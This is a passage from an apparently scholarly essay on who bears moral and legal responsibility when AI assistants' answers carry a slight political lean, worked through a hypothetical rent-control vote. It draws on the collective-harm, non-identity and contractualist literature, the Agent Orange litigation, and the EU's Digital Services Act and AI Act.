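Checks of whether a model follows such rules usually start with single answers. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using a second model to grade whether each response followed a given rule. Answers with only a slight lean would all pass, because each is graded separately.

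### Who answers for the policy

Even if the policy is a single act, it may be the work of many people. At a company like X, one employee might draft a guideline and another approve it, while others build the button or train the chatbot. By Thompson's criteria, whoever drafted the guideline on mainstream narratives clearly helped cause the lean that the audit measured, but may not have known about it. A manager who read the audit and kept the guideline would know about the lean.

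A company's decision rules also affect who can use the no-difference argument. Suppose five reviewers must all approve a guideline. Any one of them could have blocked it, so none can say that her approval made no difference. But if only three approvals are needed and all five reviewers say yes, each can truthfully say that the guideline would have passed without her. A company can remove this excuse by giving every reviewer a veto, although it would then make decisions more slowly.

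Kutz's account of joint projects applies to the reviewers under either rule, because it depends on what each person intends. In Nefsky's example, my filling a bucket with water is part of our project if I do it so that we can build a sandcastle, but not if I plan to pour the water on your head. Employees who build a button together share a project in the same way. Kutz would call each of them an "inclusive" author of what the button does, even if her work had no effect on the lean.

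Like the friend who fetched the drinks at Kutz's picnic, the employees might owe the public an explanation and a correction without deserving blame for the original mistake. Nefsky considers a stronger version of the view, that people should stay out of any joint project they expect to do harm. This would apply to employees who kept working after learning about a harmful slant. But Nefsky asks why joining such a project should be wrong if it makes no difference to the harm.

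She also questions whether someone whose act makes no difference is taking part at all. Suppose each torturer is paid $50 to turn the dial, and one agrees only after working out that his turn will not affect the victim's pain. He may intend only to earn $50 without harming anyone, not to help torture somebody. An engineer could likewise say that she was only earning her salary. Her excuse is weaker than the torturer's, because her work does help to build the button, whatever it contributes to the lean.

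### When several companies lean the same way

Treating the policy as the act works best when there is only one policy. If different companies' models lean the same way, as they mostly did in the editing experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues, there are again several agents, and each company can blame the others.

If five companies each served a fifth of the million voters in the rent-control case, and all their assistants had the same tilt, each company would change 12,000 of the 60,000 votes.

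| Companies that correct their tilt | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Fails by 60,000 votes |
| One | Fails by 36,000 |
| Two | Fails by 12,000 |
| Three | Passes by 12,000 |

Every company can truthfully say that rent control would have failed even if its own answers had been perfectly balanced.

Godoy (2017), in *What's the Harm in Climate Change?*, criticises a similar excuse. Some people argue that only states and other powerful bodies, not individuals, have a direct duty to address climate change, because one person's emissions are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause harm, arise through normal activity and have no clear victims. Godoy argues that this way of defining harm also excuses states. In the University of Reading article, Elson describes a medium-sized country that slightly reduces its flights. The effect on the climate is negligible, but some people may lose their jobs. He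 thinks it is a mistake to judge such policies one at a time, as it is with each turn of the self-torturer's dial.

The excuse is less convincing from a company with a fifth of the users than from a single driver. Changing 12,000 votes lowers support for the measure by 0.4 percentage points. If forecasters expect an even race, with a standard deviation of two points, the company's tilt has about an 8 percent chance of deciding the result. Anyone who counts expected effects will take that chance seriously, even if the measure later fails by a margin larger than the company's effect.

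Fairness may also be a reason for a company to correct its answers, since it seems unfair to keep its tilt while the others pay to remove theirs. Nefsky discusses the philosopher Garrett Cullity's argument that when a group ought to achieve something together, a member who leaves the work to others fails to do her share. Cullity accepts that this applies only once others have started. If no company has begun to correct its answers, none is taking advantage of the rest, so none has a reason of fairness to go first.

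Nefsky's more basic objection is that fairness cannot require an effort that achieves nothing. She imagines a group pushing a car up a hill. One of them, Small, is an adult with the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others' work is no easier. His pushing is therefore not a real share of the work, though it might be fair to ask him to do something else useful.

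She finds the same gap in other moral theories. Kant's Formula of Universal Law asks whether you could will that everyone act on your principle. Someone who keeps her pint of water instead of adding it to Parfit's cart can will that everyone in her position do the same, since she is not the one who is thirsty. Her principle fails the test if we describe it as refusing to help people in need, but that description is accurate only if her pint would help. The person who sets an answering policy can't rely on this gap, because she decides all the answers, and together they clearly have an effect.

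Nefsky concludes that fairness and participation matter only if the act can help. This is hard to show for one answer in a million but easy to show for a company whose assistant answers 200,000 voters. Once its competitors have begun to correct their models, fairness therefore gives the company a good reason to correct its own. Publishing a statement in favour of balanced answers would not count as doing its share. As Nefsky says of the water cart, if expressing support were enough, an altruist could keep her pint and wear a T-shirt in favour of the rescue.

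## Whether a wrong needs a wronged person: future people and statistical victims

A company that accepts responsibility for its answering policy could still ask whom it has wronged. In the rent-control case, the tilt changed 60,000 votes, but nobody can say whose. If an act is wrong only when it wrongs a particular person, a critic who can't identify that person seems to have no case.

When someone acts wrongly, the person wronged is usually easy to identify. Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, gives routine examples in which I wrong you: I feed you contaminated meat, ignore your SOS, steal your things or brazenly discount your opinions. The claim that every wrong act wrongs someone is harder to refute than the no-difference argument's premise that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off. A stranger who naps in someone's bed wrongs the owner without making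 him worse off, so the case is a counterexample to the premise but not to the claim.

### People who owe their existence to the act

Much of the debate about this claim comes from two cases Parfit described. Jane is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, a disease will kill her child at 40 instead of the child living to 80. If she refuses, she clearly wrongs her child. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80.

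Most people think that Clare ought to wait. The non-identity problem is that it is hard to say whom she wrongs if she doesn't:

1. A child conceived two months later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person.
2. So if Clare had waited, the child she has now would never have existed.
3. His life is worth living, so her choice is not worse for him.
4. The child she could have had later never exists, so her choice is not worse for that child either.
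5. An act that is worse for nobody wrongs nobody.
6. An act is wrong only if it wrongs some particular person.
7. So Clare does nothing wrong.

The same problem arises for whole societies. Suppose we choose a cheap energy policy that warms the climate, and several centuries later it greatly lowers people's quality of life and kills many of them. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children. Eventually, nobody alive would have existed under the more expensive alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Parfit asking how many of us could claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

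Parfit concludes that choosing the cheap policy would be just as wrong as if it had been worse for particular people. He calls this the No-Difference View, which holds that it makes no moral difference whether the people who suffer would otherwise have been better off or would never have existed. The view is unrelated to the no-difference argument, despite the similar name.

### Less good for people, but worse for nobody

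Parfit first defended this view with the impersonal principle that, if the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist are worse off. He came to regard this defence as a serious mistake, because many people think that this part of morality must be about what is good or bad for people. His later Wide Principle says that an outcome can be worse because it is less good for people, even if it is worse for nobody. For example, Clare's child gets a benefit of 40 years of life, while the child she could have had would have got 80.

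He also argued that we can't rank outcomes just by looking at the people who exist in both. Consider three outcomes, in which the numbers show how long each person lives:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

Only Tom exists in both A and B, and he lives longer in B, so A is worse than B. By the same reasoning, B is worse than C because of Harry, and C is worse than A because of Dick. These rankings form a circle, so they can't all be true. Parfit thinks the three outcomes are clearly equally good, since in each of them one person lives to 80 and another to 60.

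This is a good argument about which outcomes are better, but it doesn't prove that an act can be wrong without wronging anyone. Someone could accept that Clare's choice makes the outcome worse and still deny that she acts wrongly.

The philosopher David Boonin accepts step 7, at least where the child's life is worth living. He suggests that we find it hard to accept because a low quality of life is usually a sign that somebody has been made worse off, and we forget that Clare's case is an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who have the exception clearly in mind still think it wrong to use up resources that later generations will need.

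David Heyd, who also accepts that such choices are not wrong, points out that most of them affect other people too. Someone who buries broken glass in a wood and then conceives a child may have made things worse for his neighbour's child, even if not for his own, who might not have existed otherwise.

### Wronged but no worse off

Another response is to reject step 5. In an example by Gregory Kavka, a couple agree, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand him over at birth as a slave. If they had refused, they would have conceived at a different time and had a different child. If the slave's life is still worth living, he is no worse off than if his parents had refused, but they seem to have wronged him by selling him.

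*Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (2015) explains such cases by appealing to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls second-personal claims, which are demands that one person has the standing to make of another. The paper argues that a theory that judges acts only by their results has trouble explaining how the slave's parents wronged him. A theory that includes second-personal claims can say that they violated his claim not to be sold, even if treating him badly was not part of their purpose.

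It is harder to find a claim that Clare violates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* discusses a similar case, in which Mary has a child in winter because summer is slightly inconvenient. A winter child will have serious ailments, but a summer child would be a different child. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allows it. A contractualist could object that Mary shows too little respect for "her future child", whoever that turns out to be. But the only child who could make this complaint is the winter child, and if Mary had shown more respect, he would not exist.

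Most victims of the rent-control result don't face this difficulty, because they were alive before the vote. But rents affect where people live and whom they meet, so a girl born in a crowded flat six years later might owe her existence to the measure's failure. If the tilt keeps a state hostile to rent control for fifty years, more and more of the people who pay high rents will be in her position. If only people who are worse off can complain, there will be fewer possible complaints even if the damage stays the same. The No-Difference View avoids this strange implication.

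Appealing to a claim to even-handed answers would also avoid this problem, at least for people who use the assistant. A reader born after the ballot has as much claim to an even-handed answer as anyone else, even if she owes her existence to the result.

### A thousand unlucky children

Statistical victims raise a different difficulty because nobody can identify them. Contractualists disagree about whether to consider people's complaints before or after the victims become known.

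Contractualists need to say whether a wrong requires a wronged person, because they do not add up different people's complaints. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives an example in which we can either save Ann's life or spare any number of people a mild headache. Contractualists save Ann, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers.

Rüger also sets out the main case that Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, uses to show why the timing matters. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

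- Vaccine 1 saves all the children, but each of them will have one permanently paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for the other 1,000, and we know who they are.

If we consider complaints afterwards, or *ex post*, we should choose Vaccine 1, because about a thousand children will die if we choose Vaccine 2, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. If we consider complaints beforehand, or *ex ante*, each child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. That is weaker than a complaint against certain paralysis of a leg, so we should choose Vaccine 2. Vaccine 3 is the worst choice on this approach, because a thousand children can complain that it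 is certain to let them die.

Frick supports judging the choice beforehand by asking what we would choose for one child. Rüger illustrates this by valuing full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. For Ann, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. If we cared only about Ann, we would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each child's family that we did what was best for that child, given what we knew. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare similarly argues against moral theories that sometimes tell us not to do what is best in expectation for everybody.

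Judging afterwards also seems to forbid too much. Even if everyone in a large city drives carefully, their driving will almost certainly kill someone over many years, and that person loses more than anyone would lose from a ban on cars. Scanlon favoured judging afterwards in 1998 but later changed his mind, crediting Frick's work.

### Glass boxes

Rüger objects that Frick's approach makes too much depend on what we happen to know. Suppose tests have shown exactly which thousand children Vaccine 3 will fail, but the computer breaks down before anyone reads the names. As far as we know, each child has a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so Frick's approach allows the vaccine, but it would forbid the same vaccine if someone repaired the computer and read the names.

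In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the others of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the hostage inside, or at the other 25, which will disfigure those hostages and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists of both kinds tell you to save her.

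Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage can expect 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each can expect about 9.52. Judging by these prior expectations, you should let him kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

A defender of Frick could answer that before the shooting, each of the 26 hostages would have reason to ask you to choose the single shot. That is a fair reply, but it is less convincing when someone already in the ordinary box is certain to die because of your choice.

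*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk people face, not by the risk estimated from available evidence. On this view, if a child's genes already guarantee that the vaccine will fail, her complaint is not discounted, whether or not anyone can find this out. The proposal requires risks that exist independently of our ignorance, and Rüger doubts that there are any at the level of physics.

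Another difficulty, according to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that judging useful but risky practices beforehand cannot explain why their victims should be compensated. If a practice was justified to everyone in advance, it is unclear what the people it harms can complain about.

Some contractualists combine the two approaches. A pair of cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this attractive. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but would still let a driver brake for a pedestrian she can see, even if five patients would die because of the delay. A company that sets an answering policy decides in advance, with no identifiable victim in view, and may never learn whose vote the policy changed.

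### Unknown readers and known tenants

In the rent-control case, each reader had a 6 percent chance of changing her vote because of the tilt. This may be closer to Vaccine 3 with the broken computer, even though it looks like Vaccine 2, because the tilt mostly changed the votes of people who barely supported the measure before they asked anything.

Frick considers a case in which an expensive test could identify the children whom a vaccine will fail. He thinks we may use the vaccine without testing, because we only have to spend so much to identify them. An AI company may not have this excuse. If a voter's questions show that she is undecided, the company might be able to estimate cheaply how likely the tilt is to change her vote.

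The 60,000 readers may not be a definite group. If contaminated meat makes one diner in a thousand ill, some particular diner is ill, even if nobody knows who. But assistants usually choose their words partly at random. If the company had corrected the tilt, a reader might have received any of several answers and voted either way. There may be no fact about how she would have voted, only a probability. In that case, 60,000 is the expected number of changed votes, and no list of those voters exists, even in principle. A critic could still say that the company wronged every reader by changing the probability without telling her.

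No single reader has enough evidence to justify much resentment. Suppose the million readers would otherwise have split like the rest of the state, with 510,000 in favour and 490,000 against. If the tilt moved 60,000 of them from yes to no, and nobody the other way, then 550,000 voted no. The chance that the tilt changed the vote of any given reader who voted no is therefore about one in nine.

The tenants are easier to find, and many of them never used the assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case. Jeb, an Amish farmer, wants none of the benefits of air travel but lives under a flight path, and falling debris kills him. Airlines can't justify the risk to Jeb by saying it was in his own interest. A contractualist might reply that he benefits from living in a society where people are free to pursue their own goals, even if this creates small risks for others.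 The AI company would find it harder to give the tenants this reply, because people could use its assistant just as freely without the tilt.

But a tenant's complaint about money competes with the landlords' interests. Suppose a million tenants and 100,000 landlords have $500 million a year at stake, and the tilt has a one in three chance of deciding an even race. The tilt then costs each tenant about $167 a year in expectation and earns each landlord about $1,667. If contractualists compared only these amounts, one person at a time, they would have to prefer the tilt.

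Contractualists can avoid this because people may reject a principle for reasons other than their own well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a rule that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns them at random. The burden may be the same under both rules, but the racist rule also shows disrespect. Similarly, a landlord can't reasonably object to losing the benefit of a tilt if he had no claim to it. So contractualists can condemn the tilt, but only if they first establish that people have a claim to even-handed answers, which they can't do by calculating everyone's risks.

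### When each act harms someone but the whole harms nobody

Parfit's torturers seem to do no harm individually but cause severe pain together. Tomlin's *The Impure Non-Identity Problem* (2022) describes the opposite situation. An officer orders 2,000 soldiers to lay one landmine each. Many years later, each mine seriously wounds one child. If the soldiers lay 1,000 mines or more, families leave the area and have different children than they would have had by staying.

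Each soldier harms a child even though the officer's order harms nobody. The wounded children would not exist without the order, so it did not make them worse off. But if one soldier had not laid his mine, the other 1,999 mines would still have made the families leave. The same children would have been born, and one of them would not have been wounded.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks that harming people is worse than causing worse-off people to exist instead of better-off ones. Suppose an injury counts twice as much if it is a harm, so that each child's injury counts as 1 when we judge the order and 2 when we judge the soldiers. The total is then 2,000 for the officer and 4,000 for the soldiers. If defending the country is worth 3,000, the officer may give the order but the soldiers must not obey it.

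Now suppose the officer can scatter the mines by pressing a button. This is a single act, and the children owe their existence to it, so their injuries count as only 2,000. Even if the button also caused the injury of one extra child who would have existed anyway, the total would be 2,002, still far below 4,000. Tomlin thinks this would be hard to justify to the extra child. He suggests such cases may push us towards the No-Difference View, which counts the injuries equally whether the officer uses soldiers or a button.

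Someone who rejects the No-Difference View has to decide when to judge the acts together. Tomlin thinks the answer depends partly on how much authority the person in charge has, and on whether she intends the acts or merely foresees them. The case for judging the acts together is stronger when an officer commands soldiers than when a regulator relaxes pollution rules and expects factories to take advantage. It also matters whether the acts achieve their purpose only in combination.

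By this test, an answering policy closely resembles the officer's button, because software carries it out and nobody along the way can refuse. Treating the answers as one act strengthens the complaint that tenants alive before the ballot have against the company, because the policy made them worse off even if no single answer did. But it may weaken the complaint of people born decades later, because they may owe their existence to the policy's effects.

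Judging each answer separately may not help those later people either, because a single answer, unlike a landmine, may not harm any particular one of them. Tomlin describes a similar case involving a country's carbon emissions. Enough emissions kill off the plant that provides most of the country's income and cause floods, which make people migrate and so change who is born. No single emission makes anyone in the next generation worse off, and neither do all of them together.

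Tomlin thinks these people may still have a complaint if the floods come before the plant dies out. The emissions up to that point would have been enough for them to exist, and if the country had stopped there, they would have kept the plant. If the plant dies out first, they could never have existed in a world that still had it. A tenant born thirty years after the ballot could reason the same way about the assistant. If the answers that led to her birth came before those that finally ended support for rent control, she can complain about the later ones.

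### Evils without a victim

Joel Feinberg, who described accumulative harms, also thought there could be evils that give nobody a grievance. In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), he called some of them free-floating because they are not effects on anyone's interests. He thought a mother in a position like Clare's deserves blame for bringing an avoidable evil into the world, not for wronging her child.

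If Feinberg is right, a critic of the assistant need not find a victim. She could say that it is bad for a slant nobody knows about to influence a state's decisions, even if every citizen is content with the result. But people could say this about any change in opinion they dislike, and it is hard to see what evidence could refute it. Feinberg also thought that such free-floating evils almost never justify criminal punishment.

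Perhaps the wronged party is the public as a whole. Suppose a treasurer steals $10,000 from a club with a million members. Each member loses a cent and will never notice, but the club has an obvious complaint. An electorate also makes decisions as a group, and a hidden tilt in AI answers may interfere with those decisions. The public could object to that interference without identifying the readers whose votes changed.

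A group can also outlast its members. If a tilt damages a state's public debate for fifty years, most of the later voters may owe their existence to what happened in the meantime, but they belong to the same electorate. That electorate can be worse off than it would have been, even if none of its new members is. So anyone who believes that groups can be wronged in their own right can answer the non-identity problem by naming the electorate as the victim.

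The comparison with the club is limited because a club has rules about who may speak for it, and everyone agrees that it wants to keep its money. The electorate speaks mainly through ballots, and in this vote the majority got what it voted for. Contractualists also require people to object on their own behalf, not a group's. They could treat the public's complaint as shorthand for each citizen's claim to take part in a vote free from hidden interference. On that reading, the landlords, who won the vote, have the same claim as the tenants.

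The question is more complicated when several companies' assistants lean the same way without any agreement between the companies. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, discusses harms that arise from many uncoordinated acts, such as gentrification, in which wealthier people move to a poorer area and residents can no longer afford to live there. No single newcomer prices anybody out, and each move seems permissible. It seems that somebody must have done wrong, because the residents lacked a protection they ought to have had, but nobody seems to have failed in a duty.

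Kahn argues that people have duties to organise so that a collective body can prevent such harms reliably and fairly. If serious harm is close and organising would take too long, they should also avoid acts likely to contribute to it, provided that doing so could help. For AI companies, this could mean setting up joint checks for a lean that their models share, and correcting their own models in the meantime. The companies would owe these duties to everyone at risk, so the duties would apply even if no victim had come forward.

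### Who can complain

A reader whose vote changed because of the tilt, a reader who changed her mind for good reasons, and a tenant who lost the vote each have a different complaint. The table shows what each can say under several of these views.

| View | Reader whose vote the tilt changed | Reader who changed for good reasons | Tenant who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who are worse off can complain | Only if the change was bad for her | No complaint | Yes, if the tilt decided the result and the company wronged her by it |
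| People can be wronged without being worse off | Yes, about a hidden slant | Yes, about the slant but not her new opinion | Yes, if she has a claim to a fair vote |
| Contractualism, judged beforehand | A small complaint, based on her risk | A small complaint, based on her risk | A complaint based on the risk to her rent |
| Contractualism, judged afterwards | A full complaint, but she can't know it is hers | Little or none | A complaint based on her actual loss |
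| The public is the wronged party | Only as a member | Only as a member | Only as a member |

On the No-Difference View, an act can be wrong even if nobody in the table has a complaint. But someone who uses this view to object to the tilt still has to show that the outcome was less good for people overall. That is difficult if the money only moves from tenants to landlords.

A reader who changed her mind for good reasons is harder to classify. Suppose an answer mentioned that rent control had led some landlords to stop letting their homes, and she decided that this mattered more than stable rents. If she would have decided the same had the answer mentioned tenants first, the tilt did not affect her vote. If she noticed the point only because it came first, her reason may still be good, but the tilt affected which good reasons she considered. She has no cause to complain that the assistant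 informed her, but she might complain that it would have been less likely to draw her attention to an equally good reason on the other side.

The tenant has a complaint because the tilt changed the result and she was entitled to a vote without it. Losing alone would not give her one, just as it gives none to the losers in Mill's competitive examination. In the example, we know the measure would have won by two points without the tilt. A real tenant would know how much her rent had gone up, but she probably couldn't prove why the measure failed.

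## What the law does when no victim can be named: Agent Orange and European systemic risk

Courts have long dealt with harms that can be detected across a group but not in any one person, mostly in cases about poisons. During the Vietnam War, the US military sprayed South Vietnam with Agent Orange, a herbicide containing traces of the toxic chemical dioxin. Many veterans later blamed it for their cancers and for birth defects in their children, and sued the companies that made it.

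Suppose 100 people in an exposed group would have developed a certain cancer anyway, and 110 do. The exposure caused about ten of the cancers, but doctors can't tell which ten because the tumours look alike. For each patient, the chance that the exposure was the cause is 10 in 110, or about 9 percent. In an ordinary injury suit, a plaintiff must show that the defendant more likely than not caused her illness, so all 110 would lose. Lawyers call this the problem of the indeterminate plaintiff.

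Chief Judge Jack Weinstein of the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York discussed it at length in *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation* (1984), with numbers ten times as large. If 1,000 cancers become 1,100, the chance that the exposure caused any one patient's cancer is 9 percent, the same as when 100 become 110. But a court can be much surer that the exposure did harm, because luck alone would turn an expected 100 cases into 110 or more about one time in six, and an expected 1,000 into 1,100 or more only about one time in a thousand.

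### Paying everyone a share

Weinstein supposed that each cancer does $1 million of damage, so the exposure does $100 million in all. The outcome depends heavily on the rule of proof.

| Rule | Each of the 1,100 patients gets | The companies pay |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient must show that exposure more likely than not caused her cancer | Nothing | Nothing |
| The companies must show that it did not | $1 million | $1.1 billion |
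| Each patient gets a share in proportion to her chance | About $91,000 | $100 million |

The ordinary rule can also make companies pay too much. If the exposure raised the number of cancers from 1,000 to 2,100, each patient would have a 52 percent chance of being a victim. All 2,100 could then recover in full, although the exposure had harmed only 1,100 of them.

Weinstein favoured the proportional rule, with one class action for all the patients. Some courts refuse to rely on statistics alone and require evidence about the particular plaintiff. Weinstein thought this was a mistake in cases of mass exposure, because companies that had almost certainly injured thousands of people could escape liability. He also quoted the legal scholar David Rosenberg's argument that evidence about a particular person is itself probabilistic.

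Weinstein found a precedent in job discrimination cases. When an employer unfairly passes over a group of workers who outnumber the available promotions, nobody can say which of them would have been promoted. Some courts had calculated the group's total loss and divided it among the workers. These cases resemble the tilted AI answers more closely than cancer cases do, since there may be no fact about which readers would have voted differently. But Weinstein acknowledged that no court had applied the proportional rule to a mass exposure, except perhaps in a settlement.

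Another of his precedents concerned stockbrokers accused of overcharging small investors. Many of the customers would never claim their few dollars, so one court suggested lowering the fee for future customers until the brokers had given the money back. That remedy would work badly for opinion, because an assistant that favoured tenants for a year to make up for a year of favouring landlords would have given slanted answers in both years.

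### Could readers or tenants win?

Readers of the rent-control answers would fail the ordinary test for the same reason as the cancer patients. For each reader who voted no, there is only about a one in nine chance that the tilt changed her vote. For any of them to pass, the tilt would have to more than double the number of no votes. Under the proportional rule, each could claim a ninth of her loss. But a court would have to put a monetary value on a changed vote, and some readers may be glad they changed their minds.

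The tenants are in a different position, because the tilt either deprived all of them of rent control or harmed none of them. The measure got 49 percent, so they would need to show that the tilt lowered support by more than one point. Suppose a good experiment put the drop at two points, with a standard error of one point. The chance that the true drop was more than one point would then be roughly 84 percent, and if the court accepted statistical evidence, every tenant would pass the test.

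A proportional rule would be less suitable for the tenants. It would make the company pay 84 percent of their loss, when it had caused either all of the loss or none. The payments might average out over many ballots, but each would be wrong. The tenants would also have to persuade a court that the company owed them even-handed answers. Weinstein could assume an equivalent duty in his example because the law already forbids carelessly poisoning people.

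### How the Agent Orange case ended

Just before the trial, the companies settled for $180 million, or $750 for each of the 240,000 claimants. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit called this "essentially a payment of nuisance value" in *In Re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (1987). It reasoned that the companies would probably have won but could have owed billions if they lost.

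The veterans' main difficulty was that they could not show an excess of illness like the extra ten cancers. According to the appeals court, studies had found no more of the relevant illnesses among veterans than in other groups. On that evidence, a proportional rule would have given them nothing. They also could not tell which company's herbicide had exposed them, because the military had mixed different companies' herbicides in identical, unlabelled barrels. Veterans who had left the class action to sue on their own lost without a trial. The appeals court upheld this mainly because the companies had supplied a product that the government ordered, and the government knew as much about its dangers as they did.

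Weinstein then distributed the settlement without determining which veterans the herbicide had harmed. A veteran could get up to $12,000 if he had served in a sprayed area and was totally disabled by any cause other than injury. According to *Agent Orange Settlement Fund*, about 52,000 veterans or their survivors received an average of $3,800. In 1991 Congress went further and required the government to treat diseases associated with the herbicides as results of wartime service. The people who write such a rule know it will pay some claimants the herbicide never harmed, and they accept this to avoid turning away those it did.

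### Injury to one person and injury to the public

Before a US federal court considers these questions about proof, it asks whether the plaintiff has a concrete injury that is particular to her. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly linked 8,185 people to names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims only from the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to businesses. It held that for the others, the risk that someone might see the error was not a concrete injury.

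Under this rule, courts hear cases from people who seek redress for what has happened to them, and elected politicians handle most complaints that everyone shares. A court would probably not hear a case from a reader who can say only that a slanted answer had a 6 percent chance of changing her vote. A tenant whose rent went up has a concrete injury, but she must still trace it to the company.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road or a river, and a government can sue over one without naming an injured person. A private plaintiff usually has to show special damage of her own. In *Ouellette v. International Paper Co* (1985), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit let residents sue over pollution from a New York plant. Vermont had already sued over the pollution and settled, but the residents had alleged enough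 special damage to bring their own suit. The Supreme Court later held that they had to rely on New York's law, not Vermont's.

Public nuisance fits the idea that a tilt wrongs the electorate as a whole. A state's attorney general could bring the case without having to find the 60,000 voters. But no established public right protects people from a slight tilt in accurate answers, and some judges are wary of extending public nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids, ruling that the state's nuisance law did not extend that far. A two-point shift in opinion would be a much harder case, because opioids had killed many people.

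### Europe's duty to look for risks

In the European Union, a regulator can act without a plaintiff. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

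A company breaks these rules by failing to look for a risk or respond to it, so the regulator need not identify a victim. Such rules suit an accidental tilt well. In the rent-control case, nobody had the job of comparing several thousand answers, and a law like this could give somebody that job, but the tenants would get no compensation.

ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under these rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The European Commission classed it as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, 31 August 2026).

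It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) quotes the Commission describing ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", which responds to prompts partly by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users, and that many answers involve no search. Two tenants could therefore get the same answer about rent control, one from a web search and one from the model alone, and only the first answer would clearly fall under the Act.

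Vermeulen and Lemoine think the risk assessment could still cover more. Article 34 includes a service's "related systems", and they argue the chat function may be one. They also think a model's training data and the way it ranks and cites sources matter under Article 34, particularly for elections and civic discourse. The designation will let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study such risks.

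Tsirtsis and colleagues expect less from the Act. They accept that consistently slanted AI edits could harm civic discourse, but say that nobody has yet established the causal link. They also doubt that judges would call such a slant a systemic risk. Misinformation must be false or misleading, and a slightly slanted text may be neither.

The last point seems to read Article 34 too narrowly. The article mentions negative effects on elections without requiring that anybody said anything false. It also covers effects that are merely foreseeable, so the missing evidence is less of an obstacle than it would be for a tenant in court. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) are based on the premise that platforms and search engines shape "public opinion and voter behaviour". But influence is not necessarily negative, so the Commission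 would have to explain what makes a two-point shift negative.

Companies may also prefer to look for risks in other people's behavior rather than in their own services. *From First to Second Iteration*, an analysis by the European campaign groups Liberties and EPD, examines whether platforms' risk assessments treat the danger as misuse by others or as part of the service's own structure. An assessment that looked only for foreign trolls and fake candidates would miss an accidental tilt in the service's answers.

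X and LinkedIn already had these duties as large platforms, so a lean like the one in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion could have come up in X's risk assessment. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned matters such as misleading verification badges and researchers' access to data, not X's influence on opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that enforcement will become much stronger, because large technology companies firmly oppose the EU's rules.

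### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act addresses influence more directly. Its ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, although Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the Act as not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The ban is in Article 5, part of the Act's *Chapter II*. It applies if an AI system:

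- uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- aims to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Parts of this ban fit collective harms, because the harm may fall on a group and on people who never used the system. *Recital 29* adds that the ban covers "harms that may be accumulated over time" and that the company need not have intended significant harm. It counts serious damage to people's finances as significant. If a million tenants share a loss of $500 million a year, each loses $500, which might qualify.

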